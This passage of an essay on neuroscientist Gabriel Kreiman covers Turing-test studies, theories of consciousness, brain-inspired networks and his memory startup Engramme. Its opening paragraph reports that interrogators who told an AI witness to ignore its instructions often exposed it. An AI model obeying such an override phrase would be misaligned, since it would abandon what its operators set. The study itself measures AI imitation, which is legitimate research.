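The two successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. GPT-4o won only 21%, but the researchers never gave it the persona, so its low score doesn't show that it was a worse imitator than the others. Most interrogators didn't question the witnesses very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The few interrogators who said something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often.

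Judges were still often fooled when they had more time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a further experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 3.1 again won 56%. The judges' perfect record against GPT-3.5 therefore seems specific to that model and set-up, and a live judge is not a dependable safeguard against current systems.

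Benjamin Bergen's reading of these results is close to the position in Kreiman's study. The models won partly by making humanlike mistakes, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He doubts that these traits are the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

Other researchers want to stop judging AI systems by their likeness to humans. In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors proposed three replacement criteria in the journal *Science*. CHIA, a Cambridge University centre, summarises them in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). "Diversity" means judging whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" is about whether people who work with it become more capable or lose skills. "Systemicity" covers its wider and longer-term effects on society.

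These are better questions for a hospital choosing an AI system, because a diagnostic tool doesn't need to pass for a doctor. But they don't replace what Kreiman's group measured. A bank that wants to know whether its customers can spot a fake caller needs a test of imitation, whether or not the caller is intelligent.

### Whether a machine that passes would see anything

Kreiman has used the vision test to introduce the problem of consciousness. In *Visual consciousness*, a draft chapter for his book, Kreiman (2018) imagined a machine that answers any question about any image just as a person would. He wrote that most people would still deny that it has visual consciousness and would call it a very sophisticated algorithm, but he did not say whether he agreed. In *Visual Object Recognition*, Kreiman (2021) put the same question to a Harvard class on a slide, without answering it.

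Kreiman is much more definite about brains. He assumes that consciousness arises from the specific function of circuits of neurons, and that other animals have it too. The draft rejects the ideas that consciousness needs a soul or new laws of physics, and that science can never explain it. He looks for the neuronal correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of events in the brain sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing a face.

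Neurons in the retina follow every refresh of a television screen while the viewer sees a steady picture, so their activity doesn't correspond to conscious experience. To find neurons that do, researchers use binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image. The images stay the same, but the person sees first one and then the other, so neurons that switch along with the experience may underlie it. According to Kreiman's slides, few neurons in early visual areas switch this way, but most in later areas do. He, the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and Koch found such neurons in the human medial temporal lobe in 2002.

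This method depends on people, or trained monkeys, reporting what they see. It would be hard to apply to a machine built to imitate people, because such a machine could produce the same reports whether or not it experienced anything.

The draft also discusses integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and which would apply to machines directly. The theory gives any system a number, Φ (phi), for how much it is more than a collection of separate parts. In Kreiman's simplified account, one imagines cutting the system in two and calculates φ, a measure of how much the two parts affect each other. Φ is the value for the cut that matters least:

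Φ = the minimum of φ over all possible cuts

Suppose that units A and B strongly influence each other, while C neither affects them nor is affected by them. Φ for the three together is zero because cutting off C destroys no information, even though cutting between A and B would destroy a lot. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as systems grow, since 100 units can be split in two in about 6 × 10^29 ways.

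Kreiman admired the theory for making quantitative claims, but he found some of its implications hard to believe, such as a mobile phone having a Φ above zero. He wrote that engineers could in principle build artificial systems with high Φ, "yet it seems unlikely that such systems would show consciousness." This is the closest he comes in the draft to a view on machine consciousness, and he offers it as an intuition, without an argument. Because it concerns machines with high Φ, it doesn't show what he thinks about chatbots or a machine that passes his vision test.

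### Koch's case for separating the two

Koch has a much firmer view. In 2018 Poggio, who believes that a Turing test for intelligence is also one for consciousness, challenged him to lecture on the question. In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch (2018) argued that it isn't. He said that intelligence is about doing things (taking in information, learning, planning and acting), whereas consciousness is about being and can be present when a person does nothing. He described floating in a dark, silent tank until he lost all sense of his body and of time, yet was still conscious. He also estimated that about 20% of patients who seem completely unresponsive have some conscious experience.

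The patients are the better example because they show that someone can fail every behavioural test and still be conscious. Koch said that no computation was going on in either case, but a brain can be active without producing any behaviour. Neither example shows that something could pass every test and feel nothing, which is the possibility that matters for machines.

Koch relied on two further arguments for that. One is that intelligence depends mainly on the front of the cortex and conscious experience on the back. The other is integrated information theory, which predicts that a conventional computer would experience nothing even if it simulated human behaviour perfectly. On this view, consciousness depends on the physical wiring, so a machine would need hardware built more like a brain to have it. Koch and Kreiman both doubted that certain machines would be conscious, but Koch relied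 on the theory, while Kreiman was objecting to one of its implications.

### A contest between two theories

Kreiman's 2021 class also heard about a plan to test integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, with the predictions fixed in advance. The rival theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Kreiman is one of the paper's many authors.

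Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes inside the heads of epilepsy patients.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would hold the content of the experience and stay in synchrony with one another for as long as the picture was visible. Activity there did last that long, but the researchers did not find sustained synchrony. This is a serious problem for a theory in which consciousness is a matter of how the parts of a network are connected.

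Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would represent what a person consciously sees, with a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers could tell from frontal activity what category of thing a person was looking at, but they found little information there about which way it was facing, although people plainly saw that too. The second burst was generally missing. The theory's prediction that frontal and visual areas would synchronise held up better.

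The results weaken Koch's case without refuting it. The lasting activity at the back of the cortex fits his view of where experience arises, but the missing synchrony counts against the theory he used to conclude that computers feel nothing. The experiment involved only human brains, so it did not test that conclusion. It also used pictures that everyone could see clearly, so it didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. And the recordings only show which activity accompanies an experience. Kreiman told his 2021 class that the field would need causal evidence, which means stimulating neurons to produce a particular experience and silencing them to remove it.

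## Whether AI should keep borrowing from the brain

Kreiman thinks AI researchers should borrow evolution's solutions without copying most of the biological materials behind them. At his Goldilocks resolution, a model includes a neuron's activity, measured millisecond by millisecond, but omits its proteins and the complicated shape of its dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals. Dickson says early computer vision was too abstract, ignoring how brains recognise patterns, and produced brittle programs.

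The rule is more useful for deciding what to leave out of a design than what to put in. A recording of neurons at millisecond resolution contains a huge amount of detail, and a designer can't use the rule to work out which details matter. Convolutional networks, the best-known example of borrowing from the visual cortex, have no spikes or millisecond timing. The rule also doesn't cover how connections change during learning, which a designer has to decide.

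Some of the biological detail Kreiman would discard may also be useful. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. An engineer could respond by modelling dendrites or by adding layers, and the Goldilocks resolution doesn't show which would be more efficient. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, also wants a "sweet spot" between too much detail and too little, but he is interested in neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust whole brain regions over seconds to minutes. The only way to find out whether such a detail helps is to test it in a network.

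### Prediction and replay

Kreiman's lab has tried this with prediction. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, wanted a network that could learn from video without human labels. They drew on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses are about to receive. Their network, PredNet, guesses the next frame of a video and compares its guess with the frame that arrives. It passes the error up to the next layer, which tries to predict that error in turn, while top-down connections help the lower layers make their next guess. For each value, the error has two parts:

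error = [max(0, a − p), max(0, p − a)]

Here a is the actual value and p is the prediction. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and PredNet predicted 0.7, the error is (0.2, 0), which means the guess was too dark. Training reduces these errors, and the next frame always provides the actual values.

On driving footage, the researchers could estimate the car's steering angle from the features PredNet had learned. PredNet had presumably learned how a scene shifts when a car turns, because predicting the next frame requires that information. This is good evidence for learning by prediction, but weaker evidence for PredNet's brain-like wiring, since any network that predicted the road well would need similar information. Large language models also learn by prediction, in their case of the next piece of text, without PredNet's layers of error signals.

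If a network learns to recognise mugs and then trains only on laptops, it can lose its ability to recognise mugs because the new training changes the same connections. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Replay counters it by mixing old examples with new ones during training, which is loosely similar to how brains consolidate memories during sleep.

Storing pictures takes a lot of space, so in feature replay the network stores values from one of its inner layers instead. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, whereas AlexNet's next-to-last layer has 4,096 units, about 37 times fewer, though the saving in bytes is smaller if each feature needs more precision than a pixel. According to *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025), feature replay also raises fewer privacy concerns than replaying raw data and works particularly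 well with pre-trained feature extractors. If the early layers keep changing, the stored values gradually stop matching what the network would now compute for the same pictures. Kreiman worked on replay with Mengmi Zhang and others in *Variational prototype replays for continual learning*, which *Retrospective Feature Estimation for Continual Learning* (2024) cites.

Neither idea literally depends on the Goldilocks resolution. PredNet works one video frame at a time, and feature replay doesn't need to model the timing of neural activity. In both cases, engineers can take a function from the brain, such as rehearsing the past, and build it from standard parts.

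### What AI gained without neuroscience

Most recent progress in AI did not depend on new discoveries about the brain. Quanta Magazine traces the field's beginnings to neuroscience, including the 1943 model of a neuron as an on-off device and Hubel and Wiesel's work on vision. But backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce a network's error, was not directly based on neuroscience. Networks grew to dozens and then hundreds of layers in the 2010s because computer scientists learned to run many calculations at once.

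The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that artificial networks can use a wider range of mathematical operations than biological ones, and that computers improve much faster than neuroscience does. This weakens Kreiman's appeal to evolution. Evolution had to make brains out of living cells, and those brains had to grow from an embryo and run on very little power, so some of its solutions may solve problems that computers don't have.

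Even so, people who know both fields haven't given up on the brain as a source of ideas for AI. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's introduction to its interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), describes the two fields' paths as divergent, but its picture caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which Sussillo co-wrote with many others, calls for more investment in research that links the two fields.

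The best reasons for optimism are data and energy. In a 2024 episode of Brain Inspired (transcript in The Transmitter, 2024), Anthony Zador discussed how evolution and development might inspire networks that learn from less data, and how spikes might save energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. But Leo Kozachkov of IBM told Quanta Magazine that comparing this with the energy used to train AI depends on what counts as training. That figure leaves out hundreds of millions of years of evolution. More direct evidence comes from preliminary work by Ramaswamy's team, in which networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

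The dispute is about whether a design taken from the brain beats a generic one when both have the same data and computing power. To test this, researchers would have to tune both designs with equal effort and compare them at several sizes, because an advantage in a small network can disappear in a large one. The work on hidden objects by Kang and colleagues comes fairly close to such a test, where a deep feedforward network nearly matched the best recurrent ones. Kreiman's company offers a chance to run a similar comparison for memory.

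### Why Kreiman thinks memory needs its own architecture

Kreiman told the Harvard Independent in 2026 that he and Madan had started with language models, but these were "the wrong architecture for memory". He said using them was like recalling a memory with the language part of the brain. He said Engramme's large memory model uses the kind of algorithms neuroscientists use to model how the brain forms and retrieves associations.

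A user gives Engramme access to emails, meeting transcripts, photos and messages. The software turns these into a personal index, which the company calls a "memorome". It then follows what the user is doing and brings up relevant records without being asked. While someone writes in Google Docs, it might show them an article they read three years ago. For now, it works through devices such as phones and smart glasses.

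Engramme makes its most detailed case in a position paper, *Memory is not search* (2026). To search for something, a person has to know that there is something to find, and the paper argues that people don't know this about most of their memories. *Everything you need to know about memory* (2025), an Engramme blog post presenting Kreiman's views, gives the example of a man who has forgotten that his customer John has a son. Watching basketball on television reminds him that the son plays soccer and that John will be at the son's game next weekend. He could not have searched for this because he didn't know that he had forgotten it.

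In simplified notation, the two approaches are

search: m = g(q, M)

proactive recall: m = f(a, M)

where M is the stored collection, m the memory that comes back, q a query and a everything about the user's current situation. But a language model can write its own query from the situation, so that q = h(a). Search then becomes g(h(a), M), which starts from the same information as proactive recall and needs no question from the user. The authors accept that this is a feasible alternative and deserves a rigorous comparison. They predict that squeezing a rich situation into a query will lose too much, which is plausible but needs testing.

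Calling language models the wrong architecture is also too sweeping. The position paper cites *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, which showed that a modern version of the Hopfield network does essentially the same calculation as attention, the step with which a language model looks up relevant earlier text. Given a cue s and stored patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, the network returns a weighted average of the patterns:

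new s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·s)

The dot product xᵢ·s measures how well a pattern matches the cue, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. If β is 2 and two patterns have matches of 2 and 0, their weights are in the ratio e⁴ to 1, so the first makes up about 98% of the result. Language models therefore already contain a form of associative memory.

Kreiman has a better argument about scale. The models that Engramme considered could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the position paper estimates that an office worker can exchange 30 to 50 million tokens of email in a year. Video of every waking hour for 50 years would come to 292,000 hours, or about 660 terabytes at modest quality. No current language model can take in all of that at once. But search engines already handle enormous collections, so the size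 of a person's records is a reason not to give the model everything at once, but does not by itself rule out search.

### What Engramme has shown so far

The position paper compares specialised memory products with two generic methods, but does not test Engramme's own model. One method gives a language model the whole conversation history, or as much as will fit. The other lets Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, search the history in a text file.

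| Test | Whole history in view | Agent with search | Best specialised product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.931 |
| LongMemEval, small | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.946 |
| LongMemEval, medium | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.888 |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.739 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | not tested | 0.64 | 0.641 |

The ordinary agent roughly matched the specialised products, but the comparison is loose because the products ran on different language models and sometimes answered different sets of questions. On LoCoMo, the researchers also counted partly correct answers as correct, and without those the agent's score falls to 0.905.

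Engramme concludes that the tests are inadequate because they use mostly synthetic conversations, are far smaller than a lifetime of records, and nearly all rely on explicit questions. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that a brain-inspired system would do better on a harder test. The results so far suggest that a general agent with a search tool is difficult to beat.

*MemCog* (2026) reports how a memory system for conversational agents performed on ProactiveMemBench, a test of proactive recall. The full system scored 59.5 for recall when it could bring up five memories, and 44.9 without its instructions to explore memories proactively. Human judges put the precision of the memories it brought up at 91%. So instructions to a language-model agent can produce a good deal of proactive recall, though the system still missed many relevant memories. Engramme could run its own model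 on the same test.

Engramme's news and publications up to June 2026 include no benchmark or technical description of its large memory model. Competitors have been more open. Microsoft's *Memora*, for example, has a paper at a major machine-learning conference, public code, and scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Engram, a different company, takes nearly the opposite approach to Kreiman's. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, the company further trains pretrained models on a customer's information, then combines what they have learned with notes and document search.

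Engramme's public claims go well beyond its published evidence. TestingCatalog's *Engramme opens memory API beta for app developers and teams* (2026) reports the company's claims that its model is not a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and that hallucinations are "structurally impossible". The claim about hallucinations could be true in a narrow sense, because a system that returns only stored records can't invent a new one. It could still bring up the wrong John, or an email that contained false information. Engramme also says it keeps processed data instead of the originals, so an error in processing could later come back as a memory.

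Slashdot's *Neuroscientist's AI-Powered Startup Aims To Transform Human Cognition With Perfect, Infinite Memory* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Kreiman wrote that large memory models work "in the same way" as the brain. This is hard to reconcile with Engramme's 2025 blog post, which describes human memories as stories that change each time people recall them. Perfect recall would be an improvement on the brain, so the product's most attractive feature would not be borrowed from biology. That fits Kreiman's dislike of copying biology, but not his claim on LinkedIn.

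Engramme has better evidence that people want help. Its *What do people need to remember?* (2026) draws on 1,940 questions about personal memories from 134 participants, who wrote down things they had once known and needed to look up. They most often asked about their own recent actions, and roughly a fifth of the questions came up at work. But some questions, such as where the car keys are, would be hard to answer from emails and documents. The study also couldn't capture memories that people didn't know they had lost, which are central to Engramme's case against search.

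Kreiman made these claims while raising money. Harvard IQSS's *Memorious*, which uses the company's earlier name, reports an initial investment round of $3 million. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, investors were discussing a valuation of up to $1 billion. Raising money doesn't make his claims false, but investors' interest is no substitute for testing the model.

### Privacy, access and the purpose of AI

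Kreiman told the Harvard Independent that in five years Engramme would "do for memory what OpenAI did for language". He didn't define success, so it will be hard to say in 2031 whether he was right. In the longer term, he would like to "go inside the brain". He gave no date or method, and this would be very different from showing someone a reminder on a pair of glasses.

On privacy, he said there is "nothing more intimate than your memories". He promised that Engramme would be unable to read them, would store only processed, encrypted data and would let users control what they share. These are sensible protections for the user, but emails and meetings also contain the words of other people, who may never have agreed to have them stored. Deletion could be difficult too. The position paper says users should be able to make a system forget specific information, and that this matters especially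 if the system stores memories in a network's connections instead of as separate records.

Kreiman was less persuasive about unequal access. Asked whether people who could afford a perfect memory would have an advantage, he replied that not everybody has access to language models, computers or cars either. That is true, but it doesn't address the harm. Engramme (2026) predicts in a manifesto that its technology will reshape every profession, from medicine and law to the arts. If so, people without it could find it much harder to compete for work. Kreiman has been more careful about medical promises. He told the Harvard Independent that his grandmother's Alzheimer's disease had inspired him, but that Engramme is a memory aid, not a cure.

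Kreiman has said little about the risks of AI beyond his own product. The manifesto says that AI should serve humanity and support people's ambitions, and that people should remain "the architects of their own destiny". It does not discuss how AI could cause harm or how to prevent it.
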